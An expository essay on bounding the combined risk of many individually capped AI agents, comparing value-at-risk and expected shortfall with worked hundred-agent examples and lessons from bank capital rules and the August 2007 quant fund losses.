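# Allocating a global risk budget across many individually constrained AI agents

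## Many agents within their limits, and the harm they can do together

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with effects outside itself, such as paying invoices, placing orders, and changing or deleting data. Companies run such agents in groups and usually control them with per-agent caps, which limit each agent without regard to what the others do. A global risk budget limits the total risk of a fleet, meaning all the agents whose combined harm someone wants to bound, whether one operator runs them or several. Caps are easy to write and check, but the person accountable for the damage cares about the total, which can far exceed what they approved even when every agent stays within its cap.

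Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, gives the example of a firm with fifty purchasing agents. Each buys for one product line and may place orders of up to $50,000, while the firm tolerates $250,000 of unhedged exposure (commitments it has not protected itself against) over a trading day. The agents usually buy at different times, and the total stays well below the firm's limit. But when an alert about a supplier's price spike reaches all fifty at once, buying immediately is sensible for each of them. Five orders of $50,000 are enough to reach the firm's limit, and fifty would total $2.5 million.

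No agent malfunctioned, and every order passed its check. In Mohammadi's simulation of this fleet, order-by-order checks let through 2.4 times the tolerance on average, even after the firm recovers what it can from the purchases. The same thing can happen with payroll runs, data deletion, infrastructure automation or messages to customers, wherever many agents watch the same signal and can act on it before anyone adds up the result.

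### One agent's loss and the fleet's

Loss here means the harm an agent causes in a set period, measured in money. Using a single unit is a simplification, and a serious one for some fleets, since there is no agreed exchange rate between a leaked customer file and an hour of downtime. Mohammadi's design allows for a list of separate charges where money, data loss, availability and legal exposure have no common unit. A single unit makes the arithmetic much easier to follow, and the main difficulty still arises.

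Nobody knows at the start of a month what an agent's loss will be, so risk theory treats it as a random quantity: a set of possible values, with a probability for each. Those values and probabilities make up the agent's loss distribution. The numerical example used from here on has 100 agents. In any month each agent has a 0.8% chance of causing a $1 million loss, and otherwise it causes none. With *L* for one agent's loss in millions of dollars,

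$$P(L = 1) = 0.008, \qquad P(L = 0) = 0.992.$$

That is an average of one failure per agent every 125 months, or a little over ten years, so each agent is reliable by most standards.

The fleet's total loss is the sum of a hundred such quantities, and how that sum behaves depends on their joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of outcomes across the agents. The hundred separate loss distributions are not enough to determine it. Suppose that two agents each have a 0.8% chance of failing in a given month, and that both fail in the same month with probability *r*. Then the first fails alone with probability 0.008 − *r*, as does the second, and neither fails with probability 0.984 + *r*. Each agent's own chance of failure is 0.8% for any *r* from zero, if the two never fail together, to 0.8%, if they always do. Studying each agent in isolation therefore cannot show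 where in that range *r* lies.

A group of 100 agents can fail or work in 2<sup>100</sup> possible combinations, but the agents' separate failure rates fix only 100 facts about how probability is spread over those combinations. *Extreme Negative Dependence and Risk Aggregation* (2014) starts from this gap and considers all the totals that a given list of separate distributions permits. It does so because a statistical model of how risks depend on each other is extremely difficult to build, especially when there are many risks.

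### Value-at-risk and expected shortfall

A budget has to be a number, so setting one requires a risk measure, which reduces a loss distribution to a single number. Banks and their regulators have mostly used two risk measures.

Value-at-risk, or VaR, is the loss exceeded with no more than a set probability. At the 99% level that probability is 1%, and the formula is

$$\mathrm{VaR}_{99\%}(L) = \min\{x : P(L > x) \le 0.01\}.$$

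For one agent in the example, the chance of a loss above *x* = 0 is 0.8%, which is below 1%, so the 99% VaR is zero. By this measure, the agent carries no risk. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, traced this result to the definition of VaR as the *smallest* loss among the worst 1% of cases. The size of the other losses in that 1% doesn't affect the figure. If the $1 million loss were a $1 billion loss with the same 0.8% probability, the 99% VaR would still be zero.

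They proposed to ask for the *average* loss over the worst cases instead. The answer is expected shortfall, or ES. It averages the VaR over every level from 99% to 100%:

$$\mathrm{ES}_{99\%}(L) = \frac{1}{0.01}\int_{0.99}^{1}\mathrm{VaR}_u(L)\,du.$$

For the single agent, VaR is zero at every level up to 99.2% and $1 million at every level above it. The integral is therefore 0.008 × $1 million, and dividing by 0.01 gives a 99% ES of $0.8 million. Counting months gives the same result. If the agent fails in eight of 1,000 months, the worst ten months include eight with a $1 million loss and two with no loss, so their average loss is $0.8 million.

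The wording needs care, because two natural shortcuts give wildly different answers. One is to average all losses at or above the VaR. Here the VaR is zero, every month qualifies, and the average comes to $8,000. The other is to average only losses strictly above the VaR, which leaves nothing but the failures and gives $1 million. The trouble is that the agent's loss jumps from nothing to $1 million with no values between, so neither shortcut picks out exactly 1% of cases. Acerbi and Tasche's definition repairs the first shortcut with a correction term. With *v* for the VaR, and with signs changed because they worked with profits and not losses,

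$$\mathrm{ES}_{99\%}(L) = \frac{1}{0.01}\Big(E\big[L\,\mathbf{1}_{\{L \ge v\}}\big] - v\,\big(P(L \ge v) - 0.01\big)\Big).$$

The first part adds up all losses of at least *v*, weighted by probability, and the second subtracts whatever goes beyond the worst 1%. With *v* = 0 there is nothing to subtract, and the formula again gives 0.008 ÷ 0.01, or $0.8 million. Most versions of ES agree when losses vary smoothly, but they can differ when the loss distribution has jumps, as it does for agents that mostly do no harm and occasionally do a lot. Acerbi and Tasche (2002) warned in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* that a careless version can lose coherence, the property that makes ES attractive. A coherent risk measure meets four axioms, one of which VaR breaks.

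The global risk budget can now have a precise form. Write ρ for the chosen risk measure and *B* for the budget, and the requirement on the hundred agents is

$$\rho(L_1 + L_2 + \dots + L_{100}) \le B.$$

A figure for *B* means little without a specified measure, level and period, as the same agent's figures of zero and $0.8 million show. The measure applies to the sum of the agents' losses, so the budget depends on their joint distribution, which the separate records don't determine. *Value at risk and the diversification dogma* (2016) makes this point for VaR, then works through two extreme cases, independent losses and losses with perfect positive dependence.

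### Three patterns of failure with the same agents

The hundred-agent example uses both of those extremes and one case between them.

In the independent pattern, each agent fails with probability 0.8%, whether or not any other agent fails. An operator roughly assumes this, often without noticing, when agents are approved one at a time.

The common-shock pattern adds a shared cause. A common shock is one event that raises many agents' chance of harm at once, such as a price alert or a flaw in a model that they all run on. Here a shock arrives in 1.2% of months. In a month with a shock, each agent fails with probability one half. In a month without one, each fails with probability of about 0.2%. Once it is settled whether the month has a shock, the agents fail or work independently of each other. The 0.2% follows from the requirement that each agent's overall rate stay at 0.8%:

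$$0.012 \times 0.5 + 0.988 \times q = 0.008, \qquad q \approx 0.00202.$$

So three quarters of an agent's failures come from shocks, although shocks arrive only about once in seven years. A fleet has roughly a 75% chance of running for two years without meeting one. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) uses the same construction for a fleet built on one foundation model (a large general-purpose model that many applications share). The event is rare, and exposed agents have a high chance of harm when it occurs and a low baseline chance when it does not.

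In the comonotone pattern, either all hundred agents fail together, with probability 0.8%, or none does. Comonotone losses always rise and fall together, so pooling them brings no diversification. Real fleets will seldom be this extreme, but a hundred copies of one program, given the same input and the same faulty instruction, could come close.

The patterns already come apart for a single pair of agents.

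| Pattern | A given agent fails | Two given agents both fail | The second fails, if the first has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.8% | 0.0064% | 0.8% |
| Common shock | 0.8% | 0.30% | about 38% |
| Comonotone | 0.8% | 0.8% | 100% |

A per-agent check can measure only the first column of figures. An auditor who tests any one agent finds the same failure rate in every pattern, with a 99% VaR of zero and a 99% ES of $0.8 million. But two given agents are about 47 times as likely to fail together with the common shock as with independence, and 125 times as likely when the losses are comonotone.

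### From single banks to the financial system

Bank regulators faced this problem on a large scale in the crisis that began in 2007. Their main tool was the capital requirement, which made each bank hold enough of its own funds to absorb losses. In *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation*, Brunnermeier, Crocket and colleagues (2009) argued that this approach rested on a fallacy of composition, because it assumed that making each bank safe would make the system safe. For example, a prudent bank sells an asset when it becomes riskier, but if many banks do the same, the price collapses and forces them to take further steps to protect themselves. The danger is greater the more the banks' behavior has a common driver. They also pointed out that highly regulated institutions were at the heart of the crisis, so extending the existing rules to more firms would not have fixed the problem.

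Regulators distinguish microprudential regulation, which concerns the stability of individual institutions, from macroprudential regulation, which concerns the stability of the financial system as a whole. The term "macroprudential" goes back to work on international bank lending in the late 1970s. The Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, noted in *The term "macroprudential"* (2010) that few people used the word before the financial crisis and that it then became a buzzword. The bank's *Systemic risk* (2010) separates two dimensions of the problem. The first is the build-up of danger over time, as banks run down their margins of safety in a boom. The second is the spread of damage across institutions at a given moment through links and common exposures, and it carries over most directly to a fleet of agents.

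Nagaraj and Lee, economists in the Federal Reserve System writing in their own names, explicitly apply ideas about financial stability to AI agents. Financial stability depends on problems being mostly confined to one institution, so that the others can absorb them. This condition fails when many agents run on one foundation model, because a single fault in the model reaches all of them. Central bankers have begun to voice the same worry about markets. Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden warned that trading agents could amplify volatility if they react in unison (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In November 2026 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined what happens when many agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

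Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr warned that month of herd-like behavior in trading, Reuters reported in *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) adds that he meant traders who use a small group of AI models trained on overlapping data. These warnings describe a mechanism but don't measure it. In the Fed's own survey, 87% of contacts named AI as a salient risk. That figure supports the warnings less than it might seem to, because the worries Reuters lists from the survey are cyberattacks, complex AI-related financing and a slowdown in AI earnings.

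The analogy with finance may also be limited. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, take the term "systemic risk" from finance, but they note that the interactions behind a financial collapse probably will not recur in any other domain. Nagaraj and Lee see another difference in capital, which works for banks because it is in the same unit as the loss and can cover it afterwards. A reserve fund cannot undelete a database or recall a disclosed secret. The mathematics of total losses still applies, because it is the same whether the losses come from loans or from software.

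Operators and regulators have six main options. They can limit each agent separately; express the limits in a subadditive risk measure, under which the combined risk never exceeds the sum of the individual risks; divide one budget according to each agent's marginal contribution to total risk (Euler allocation); estimate how often agents fail together; count every action against a shared account before it takes effect; or remove the shared cause of failures. The choice depends on three disputed questions: whether total harm is just the sum of the agents' separate harms, how alike AI agents behave and what makes them fail together, and who could hold the budget and how agents and firms would respond to it.

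## Limiting each agent on its own

Per-agent caps are popular because they are simple to enforce. A cap on a purchasing agent, for example, can be built into the tool it uses to place orders, where each check is a single comparison. The check doesn't require messages to other agents, so it still works when a central server is down, and a company can apply it without learning what another company's agents are doing. When a cap is broken, it is clear whose agent broke it.

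Banks have found that setting limits individually also provides stability. Gordy (2002) points out in *A Risk-Factor Model Foundation for Ratings-Based Bank Capital Rules* that many large banks assign capital to loans one at a time even when they own a model of their whole portfolio. Their managers would resist a system in which a loan could become unprofitable overnight only because the rest of the bank's lending had changed. An engineer whose agent lost half its spending limit because another team had launched twenty agents would probably object too.

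A hard cap on each agent crudely bounds the total. If none of the fifty purchasing agents can order more than $5,000 of goods in a day, the fleet cannot order more than $250,000. But this cuts each agent's daily limit to a tenth of its former $50,000 to guard against the rare day when all fifty buy at once. Few operators would accept that. They instead base caps on what one agent reasonably needs and assume that the agents won't all reach them on the same day. Bank regulators have relied on a similar assumption for decades, and they have a theory of when it is justified.

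### When separate charges add up

The 1988 Basel Accord, an international agreement on bank capital, required banks to hold capital equal to 8% of the value of their commercial loans, however risky the borrower. Banks responded by moving safe loans off their books and keeping risky ones, which earned more for the same amount of capital. Regulators therefore wanted requirements that varied with risk. They did not yet trust banks' own portfolio models, because the results were hard to compare between banks and there was too little data to validate them. As a compromise, they based the requirement for each loan on its own characteristics, regardless of what else was in the portfolio.

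For such charges to make sense, their sum has to match the risk of the portfolio. Vasicek (2002), in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, supplies the simplest model in which it does. Each borrower *i* has a score

$$X_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,Y + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_i,$$

and defaults if the score falls below a threshold. *Y* is a common factor, such as the state of the economy, and *Z<sub>i</sub>* is the borrower's own luck. All of these are independent standard normal variables (bell curves with mean zero and variance one). The number ρ, between zero and one, is the correlation between any two borrowers' scores. To give every borrower a default probability of *p*, the threshold must be Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. For a fleet of agents, *Y* could stand for the condition of the model they all run on.

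Now hold *Y* fixed. The remaining luck is independent from one agent to the next, so in a large fleet it averages out, and the share of agents that fail settles at the failure probability for that value of *Y*. The only uncertainty left is *Y* itself. Its worst 1% of values lie below −Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.99), and putting that value into the failure probability gives the share of the fleet that fails at the 99% VaR. For a general level *q*,

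$$\text{conditional failure rate} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)+\sqrt{\rho}\,\Phi^{-1}(q)}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right).$$

In the hundred-agent example *p* is 0.8%, so Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) is −2.409, and Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.99) is 2.326. With ρ = 0.2 the fraction is (−2.409 + 0.447 × 2.326) ÷ 0.894, or −1.53, and the failure rate is 6.3%. If each agent has $1 million at stake, the fleet VaR is about $6.3 million. With ρ = 0.5 the rate is 14% and the VaR is $14 million. The average monthly loss is $0.8 million in both cases.

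Dividing by a hundred gives a charge per agent of $63,000 at ρ = 0.2 and $140,000 at ρ = 0.5. By adding up these charges, an operator with a global risk budget of $10 million in 99% VaR could run about 160 such agents at the lower correlation and about 70 at the higher one.

Gordy showed that this also works for loans that, unlike Vasicek's, differ in size, default probability and sensitivity to the common factor. No single loan can be more than a tiny share of the portfolio, and only one common factor can link the borrowers. If losses rise as that factor gets worse, the portfolio's 99th-percentile loss occurs when the factor is at its own 99th percentile. In that state, the luck of individual loans averages out, and the total loss is the sum of the loans' expected losses. A regulator can therefore charge each loan its expected loss in that one bad state, and the charges will add up to the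 portfolio's VaR. The internal-ratings approach in Basel II, the successor to the 1988 rules, rests on this result.

The theorem is the best theoretical defense of separate limits, but it doesn't support caps derived from an agent's own track record. In the last section, each agent's own 99% VaR was zero, while here the same agent carries a charge of $63,000. The difference comes entirely from ρ, which nobody can find by testing one agent. Someone has to estimate ρ for the fleet and build it into the charges, and then the agents can be checked one by one.

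### Where the two conditions break

A fleet of a hundred agents is small for a result that assumes a very large portfolio. *An analytic approach to credit risk of large corporate bond and loan portfolios* finds that a large-portfolio approximation of this type works well for about 300 similar exposures, but needs at least 800 if they differ much. Vasicek corrects for the error by replacing ρ with ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n* for *n* equal loans, which raises the fleet VaR at ρ = 0.2 only from $6.3 million to $6.5 million.

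Gordy finds that the required margin shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n* and matters most for very safe borrowers. For 200 loans with a default rate of 1.25%, he calculates a 99.5% VaR of 5.2% of the portfolio, compared with 4.8% in the limit of infinitely many loans. With a default rate of 0.06%, the VaR is 0.72%, about double the limit of 0.36%. Operators of very reliable agents should therefore expect a larger relative error.

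The single-factor condition is much harder to meet. Gordy calls it empirically untenable and offers no simple fix. He imagines merging a portfolio of American loans with a second portfolio. If the second is also American, the combined VaR is the sum of the two VaRs. If it contains European loans, the combined VaR is lower than the sum, because the two economies do not always turn down together. The right charge for an American loan then depends on what else the bank holds, which the charges were meant to avoid.

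Agents can also share several risk factors. Some might fail because of a flaw in their foundation model, others because a payment service goes down or a data feed carries a false price. A charge calibrated on a varied population of agents would be too low for a fleet whose agents all have the same weaknesses. Gordy similarly warns that charges calibrated on a broad international index may significantly understate the capital a regional or specialized lender needs.

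Vasicek has some evidence on the other side. He simulated a real bank's 479 loans with fourteen common factors, and his one-factor curve still fitted the tail of the losses reasonably well. But he fitted the curve to a simulation of the whole portfolio, so the result doesn't show how to find the right charge for each loan in advance.

### Every agent at zero, and the fleet at $45 million

Suppose the operator skips the calibration and instead limits each agent's own VaR. All hundred agents meet even the strictest such limit, which is zero, but the fleet's VaR still depends on which of the three patterns holds.

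| Pattern | Sum of the agents' own 99% VaRs | Fleet's 99% VaR | Chance of losing over $40 million in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | $0 | $3 million | practically none |
| Common shock | $0 | $45 million | 1.2% |
| Comonotone | $0 | $0 | 0.8% |

The caps fail even in the independent pattern. With a hundred agents, the chance of more than two failures in a month is 4.7%, and the chance of more than three is 0.9%, so the group's 99% VaR is $3 million, although each agent's own VaR is zero. VaR is therefore not subadditive, since the group's VaR exceeds the sum of the individual VaRs. This happens without any correlation, because each agent's failure is too rare to affect its own VaR, but some failures are likely among a hundred agents.

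The common shock makes the gap fifteen times larger. Shocks are just frequent enough to affect the 99% VaR, and about half the fleet fails in each. Gordy's method would have worked well here because the example has one common factor and equal stakes. The 99th-percentile state is a month with a shock, in which each agent's expected loss is $0.5 million, so the charges would total $50 million and cover the $45 million.

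The protection is fragile, however. Suppose shocks came in 0.9% of months instead of 1.2%, and ordinary failures became slightly more common, so that each agent's failure rate stayed at 0.8%. The 99th-percentile month would then be an ordinary one, and the fleet's VaR would drop from $45 million to $3 million, even though shocks would be only a quarter less frequent and half the agents would still fail in each one.

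The comonotone figure is the most misleading in the table. This fleet loses all $100 million when it fails, but its VaR is zero because failure is slightly rarer than the cutoff. An operator who compared fleets by VaR would choose a hundred copies of one program over a hundred independent ones, and would report that risk had fallen from $3 million to zero.

Gordy describes the same reversal for loans, where VaR first rises with correlation and then shrinks while the probability of a cataclysmic loss keeps growing. Under Vasicek's formula, with *p* = 0.8% and *q* = 99%, the fleet VaR peaks at about $27 million when ρ is near 0.93, then falls to $17 million at 0.99 and $0.4 million at 0.999.

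Raising the cutoff helps, but it still misses rarer failures. At 99.5%, the three fleets have VaRs of $4 million, $51 million and $100 million, which ranks them correctly. Each agent's own VaR also rises from zero to $1 million, so the limits would bind. But agents that fail in 0.4% of months would still have a VaR of zero, as these agents did at the old cutoff. As Gordy notes, a bank can exploit this by moving a loan that rarely defaults into a portfolio of its own, where its VaR is zero. Splitting a fleet into separately approved agents has the same effect, whether or not anyone intends it.

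### The quant funds in August 2007

Separately managed portfolios have lost money together on a scale that was nearly impossible according to their own risk models. In the week of August 6, 2007, several hedge funds that traded shares by computer model suffered record losses. They held some shares and bet against others in equal amounts, which should have protected them from market swings, and the S&P 500 rose on the first two days of heavy losses. The press reported month-to-date losses of 5% to 30% at some of the most consistently profitable hedge funds. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer described 25-standard-deviation moves several days in a row.

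The funds did not publish their trades, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, used a simple stand-in strategy that bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and bet against those that had done better. It lost 6.85% from August 7 to August 9, when its normal daily swing in 2006 was about half a percent. With borrowing at a level they thought typical, it would have lost over a quarter of its capital in those three days. It made most of that back on August 10.

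They infer from the quick rebound that the companies behind the shares had not changed in value. They hypothesize that one or more large funds sold in a hurry, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments, and pushed prices against everyone who held similar positions. Many funds did hold similar positions, because they searched the same historical data for patterns and many used the same few commercial risk models. The funds had also borrowed more as returns shrank, since the stand-in strategy would have needed leverage of almost nine to one in 2007 to earn what it had earned at two to one in 1998. Nobody outside the funds could see how crowded the trade had become.

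Some funds probably did exceed their limits, and the limits then made the losses worse. Khandani and Lo think that funds cut their positions on August 8 and 9 either voluntarily or because they had exceeded the borrowing and risk limits set by their lenders. They call these simultaneous cuts, which deepened the losses, "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous." The same thing happens when prudent banks all sell at once, and it could happen with a fleet of agents that all stop, sell or switch supplier on reaching a cap.

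The size of a loss is fixed in the hundred-agent example, but in August 2007 the funds' own selling moved the prices that determined their losses. Khandani and Lo argue that standard VaR models no longer hold when a strategy is popular enough for that to happen.

They stress that they inferred all of this from one simulated strategy and public data, without access to any fund's records. A second study with the same main title, Khandani and Lo (2011), used transactions data and gave a somewhat different account, though shared positions remain central to it. It attributes the losses to funds reducing their positions throughout July and early August, combined with a temporary withdrawal of capital from August 8 by market-makers, who cushion price moves by standing ready to buy and sell.

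### Trading algorithms that pass their audits

*Liquidity-Based Audit of AI and Algorithmic Trading Strategies* (Aldridge, 2026) presents a theorem meant to express the gap between individual checks and total harm as a formula. The theorem builds on an audit that an outsider can run on a single algorithm without seeing its code. The auditor computes the covariance between the costs the algorithm faced, such as price movements, and the positions it took. Under certain conditions, this covariance equals the algorithm's regret, which is its extra cost compared with a benchmark that knows the expected costs in advance. The algorithm passes if the covariance stays below a threshold. Auditing a year of daily data on a hundred assets takes only a few million arithmetic operations.

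The theorem then considers *N* algorithms at once. It assumes that each algorithm's positions are a linear function of its costs, and that the costs consist of common factors plus independent noise. Total regret is then the sum of the individual regrets plus a term for every pair of different algorithms, which depends on their shared exposure to the common factors. With a hundred algorithms there are 100 individual terms and 9,900 cross terms, and a regulator who audits firms one at a time never computes the cross terms. If the algorithms are identical, the result simplifies to

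$$\text{total regret} = N \times \text{individual regret} \times \big[1+(N-1)\,\rho_{\text{sys}}\big],$$

where ρ<sub>sys</sub> is the share of an algorithm's regret that comes from the common factors. If that share is zero, separate audits are enough. If it is one, total regret grows with the square of the number of algorithms.

Aldridge uses American stock prices from 2016 to 2025 to estimate a share of 0.27 in normal years and 0.61 in the worst months of 2020. For a hundred algorithms, the expression in brackets is then about 28 in normal times and about 60 in the crisis. These numbers are weak evidence about AI, because Aldridge uses how closely individual stocks followed the market as a proxy for how similarly the algorithms behave. Researchers have begun to measure directly how alike AI models are.

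The derivation also has a gap. Aldridge defines total regret by multiplying each algorithm's costs by its *own* positions and adding the results. Taken literally, that sum has no cross terms and equals the total of the individual regrets. The cross terms require a further assumption, that one algorithm's positions raise the others' costs. This is plausible when the algorithms trade in the same market and move its prices, as in August 2007, but it means the theorem effectively assumes the interaction it is meant to reveal. The audit also tests a covariance, so passing it does not guarantee that losses stay within a limit.

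The expression in brackets does hold without that assumption for a more familiar quantity. If any two of *N* identical agents have losses with correlation *r*, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(L_1+\dots+L_N) = N\,\mathrm{Var}(L_1)\,\big[1+(N-1)\,r\big],$$

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. In the hundred-agent example *r* is zero for the independent pattern, about 0.37 for the common shock and one for the comonotone pattern. The standard deviation of the fleet's monthly loss is $0.9 million, $5.5 million and $8.9 million respectively, though each agent's own variance is the same throughout. A cap on individual variance would pass all three fleets.

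Aldridge proposes, among other remedies, a cap on each algorithm's position that shrinks as the number of algorithms grows and as their strategies become more alike. An operator could still enforce this cap on each agent separately, but would have to reset it whenever the rest of the fleet changed. The operator would therefore lose the stability that made separate limits attractive to banks.

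## Limits that add up to a bound on the total

Separate limits can bound a fleet's total risk even when nobody knows how the agents' failures are related, provided the operator states the limits in a subadditive risk measure. ES is subadditive, though VaR is not. An operator can therefore divide a budget into ES limits, check each agent against its own limit, and know that the fleet is within the budget if they all pass.

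### Four axioms for a risk measure

Subadditivity is one of four properties that *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed for any measure of risk. A measure is coherent if it has all four. In the table, *L* and *M* are the losses of two agents and ρ is the measure.

| Axiom | Condition | Meaning for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If *L* ≤ *M* in every outcome, then ρ(*L*) ≤ ρ(*M*) | An agent that never does more harm than another cannot have the higher risk |
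| Translation invariance | ρ(*L* + *c*) = ρ(*L*) + *c* for any fixed amount *c* | A certain extra cost of $10,000 a month adds exactly $10,000 to the risk |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(*aL*) = *a*ρ(*L*) for any *a* ≥ 0 | Doubling every loss an agent can cause doubles its risk |
| Subadditivity | ρ(*L* + *M*) ≤ ρ(*L*) + ρ(*M*) | Two agents together are no riskier than the sum of their separate risks |

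VaR satisfies the first three but not the fourth. A budget made of separate limits needs only the fourth, which helps because Nagaraj and Lee argue that two of the others fit AI agents badly. One is translation invariance, which lets a bank set a dollar of capital against a dollar of loss. Human review and other safeguards don't offset harm at a fixed rate, since a reviewer catches an uncertain share of harmful actions. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, the benefit of an extra unit of safeguards fell by nearly a factor of ten between the first unit and the last.

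They also drop positive homogeneity, because doubling a deployment can more than double the risk once the human reviewers are overloaded. They assume convexity instead, under which the risk of an average is at most the average of the risks. Convexity bounds the risk of the fleet's average loss per agent, but extending that bound to the total loss of a hundred agents requires homogeneity, so convexity alone doesn't support a budget of separate limits.

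### Why ES limits add up

Embrechts and Wang (2015), in *Seven Proofs for the Subadditivity of Expected Shortfall*, collect several routes to the result. The shortest starts by rewriting ES as a worst case. Choose any event *A* that has a probability of 1%, and average the agent's loss over that event. ES is the highest average that any choice of *A* can produce:

$$\mathrm{ES}_{99\%}(L)=\max_{P(A)=0.01}E[L\mid A].$$

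Choosing the agent's worst 1% of cases gives the maximum average loss. Swapping some of those cases for others with the same total probability cannot raise the average, because every case removed has a loss of at least the VaR and every case added has a loss of at most the VaR. If many cases have the same loss, as months without a failure do, a random draw can decide which of them belong to the event.

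Now let *S* be the fleet's total loss, and let *A*\* be the worst 1% of cases for the fleet. Then

$$\mathrm{ES}_{99\%}(S)=E[S\mid A^*]=\sum_{i=1}^{100}E[L_i\mid A^*]\le\sum_{i=1}^{100}\mathrm{ES}_{99\%}(L_i).$$

The second equality holds because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, however the losses depend on each other. The inequality holds because *A*\* is only one of the events with a probability of 1%, and no such event can give an agent a higher average loss than its own ES. For example, if there are 1,000 equally likely months, no agent can lose more during the fleet's ten worst months than during its own ten worst.

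If agent *i* has an ES limit of *b<sub>i</sub>* and the limits sum to *B*, the fleet's ES is at most *B*. The proof assumes that the fleet's harm is the sum of the agents' separate harms, but it doesn't use correlations or a model of shared causes.

Embrechts and Wang connect the worst-case form to stress testing, in which a bank calculates its losses under a set of bad scenarios. Adding up ES limits is equivalent to testing each agent in its own worst scenario and summing the losses. The fleet can face only one scenario at a time, so the sum usually overstates the fleet's risk, but it can't understate it.

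### The bound on the hundred agents

Each agent in the example has a 99% ES of $0.8 million, so the sum is $80 million. The fleet's own ES depends on the pattern of failures.

| Pattern | Sum of the agents' 99% ES | Fleet's 99% ES | Part of the bound used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | $80 million | $4.0 million | 5% |
| Common shock | $80 million | $51.5 million | 64% |
| Comonotone | $80 million | $80 million | 100% |

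If failures are independent, the worst 1% of months are those with four or more failures and a few of those with three. With the common shock, they are the five sixths of shock months with the most failures, when an average of 51.5 agents fail. For the comonotone fleet, the worst 1% consists of the 0.8% of months in which it loses $100 million and another 0.2% in which it loses nothing, so the average loss is $80 million.

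The comonotone fleet reaches the bound exactly because, as Wang and Zitikis (2020) note, the ES of a sum of comonotone losses always equals the sum of their individual ES values. Nobody can therefore derive a smaller upper bound from the agents' separate records alone. Unlike 99% VaR, ES also ranks the three fleets in a sensible order.

ES is also less fragile than VaR. The slightly rarer shocks that cut the fleet's VaR from $45 million to $3 million lower its ES only from $51.5 million to about $45 million. Embrechts, Wang and Wang (2014) prove more generally, in *Aggregation-Robustness and Model Uncertainty of Regulatory Risk Measures*, that if each loss's own distribution stays fixed, a slight change in how the losses depend on each other changes ES only slightly but can make VaR jump. In one of their examples, two quantities each range evenly from 0 to 1, and their sum is always either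 0.5 or 1.5. The 50% VaR of the sum is 0.5, but mixing in even the smallest amount of independence raises it to 1.

The guarantee depends on the definition of ES that Acerbi and Tasche recommend. If ES were instead calculated by averaging all losses at or above the VaR, the hundred agents' figures would sum to $0.8 million, but the independent fleet's figure would be $3.2 million, four times the supposed bound.

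Bank regulators have switched to ES too. The Basel Committee, which drafts international rules for banks, proposed in 2012 and 2013 to replace VaR with ES for market risk, the risk of losses from price movements. Wang and Zitikis call ES the most important risk measure in banking practice since that transition. The change had critics, and Embrechts and colleagues report that VaR is easier to check against later losses and less sensitive to errors in a single loss distribution. They also report that some researchers consider violations of subadditivity rare in practice, but the independent pattern showed that these violations are not rare for agents that seldom fail.

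### The worst possible VaR

An operator who prefers VaR could still protect the fleet by using the highest VaR that any pattern of failures allows, which is $79 million for the hundred agents.

It can arise if trouble comes in about 1.013% of months (0.8 ÷ 79), and exactly 79 of the hundred agents, chosen at random, fail in each of those months. No agent fails in other months. Each agent then fails with probability 1.013% × 0.79 = 0.8%, as required. Losses of $79 million occur in more than 1% of months, so the VaR is $79 million. It cannot reach $80 million, because the fleet averages 0.8 failures a month. At that average, 80 or more failures can occur in at most 1% of months, which is too rare to affect the VaR.

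This pattern produces a worse VaR than perfect dependence does. The comonotone fleet in a sense wastes 21 failures, because it concentrates all hundred in months too rare to affect VaR. The worst pattern spreads the same failures over just enough months to cross the 1% threshold.

Two results explain why $79 million is so close to $80 million. In *Mass transportation and risk bounds*, Rüschendorf (2024) states that the fleet's VaR is at most its ES, which is at most the sum of the agents' ES. Embrechts and colleagues prove that the worst possible VaR and the worst possible ES converge as the number of risks grows, even if the risks have different distributions, provided these meet mild conditions. An operator who knows nothing about dependence therefore saves almost nothing by budgeting in VaR rather than ES.

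The operator would also find the worst VaR harder to compute. The worst ES of a fleet is the sum of the agents' individual ES, but the worst VaR generally has no formula. *Model uncertainty and VaR aggregation* (Embrechts, Puccetti and Rüschendorf, 2013) develops a numerical algorithm to find it for large portfolios.

### What a $10 million budget allows and costs

An ES budget also limits how often large losses occur. Suppose that losses are never negative and that the fleet loses at least *x* with probability *a*, where *x* is greater than *B*. This probability cannot exceed 1%, because the worst 1% of cases would then average at least *x* and break the budget. The cases therefore all fit inside an event with a probability of 1%, over which the average loss is at least *ax* ÷ 0.01. That average can be no more than *B*, so

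$$P(S\ge x)\le 0.01\times\frac{B}{x}\qquad\text{for }x>B.$$

With a budget of $10 million, the fleet can lose $20 million or more in at most 0.5% of months, and $100 million or more in at most 0.1%. A fleet that complies with the budget can still lose more than $10 million in a month, and could lose $100 million about once every 83 years.

Dividing the $10 million equally gives each agent an ES limit of $100,000. An agent that loses $1 million when it fails has an ES of $1 million × *p* ÷ 0.01 for any failure rate *p* up to 1%. Its failure rate must therefore fall from 0.8% to 0.1%. Alternatively, the operator could keep the failure rate at 0.8% and limit the loss from any failure to $125,000. If the fleet doubles to two hundred agents, each share halves to $50,000 and the permitted failure rate halves to 0.05%, though no agent has become more dangerous.

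The comonotone fleet needs all of that improvement, but the independent fleet's ES was already $4.0 million without it. Euler allocation, which divides the budget according to each agent's contribution to the total, avoids this waste but requires an estimate of how failures depend on each other.

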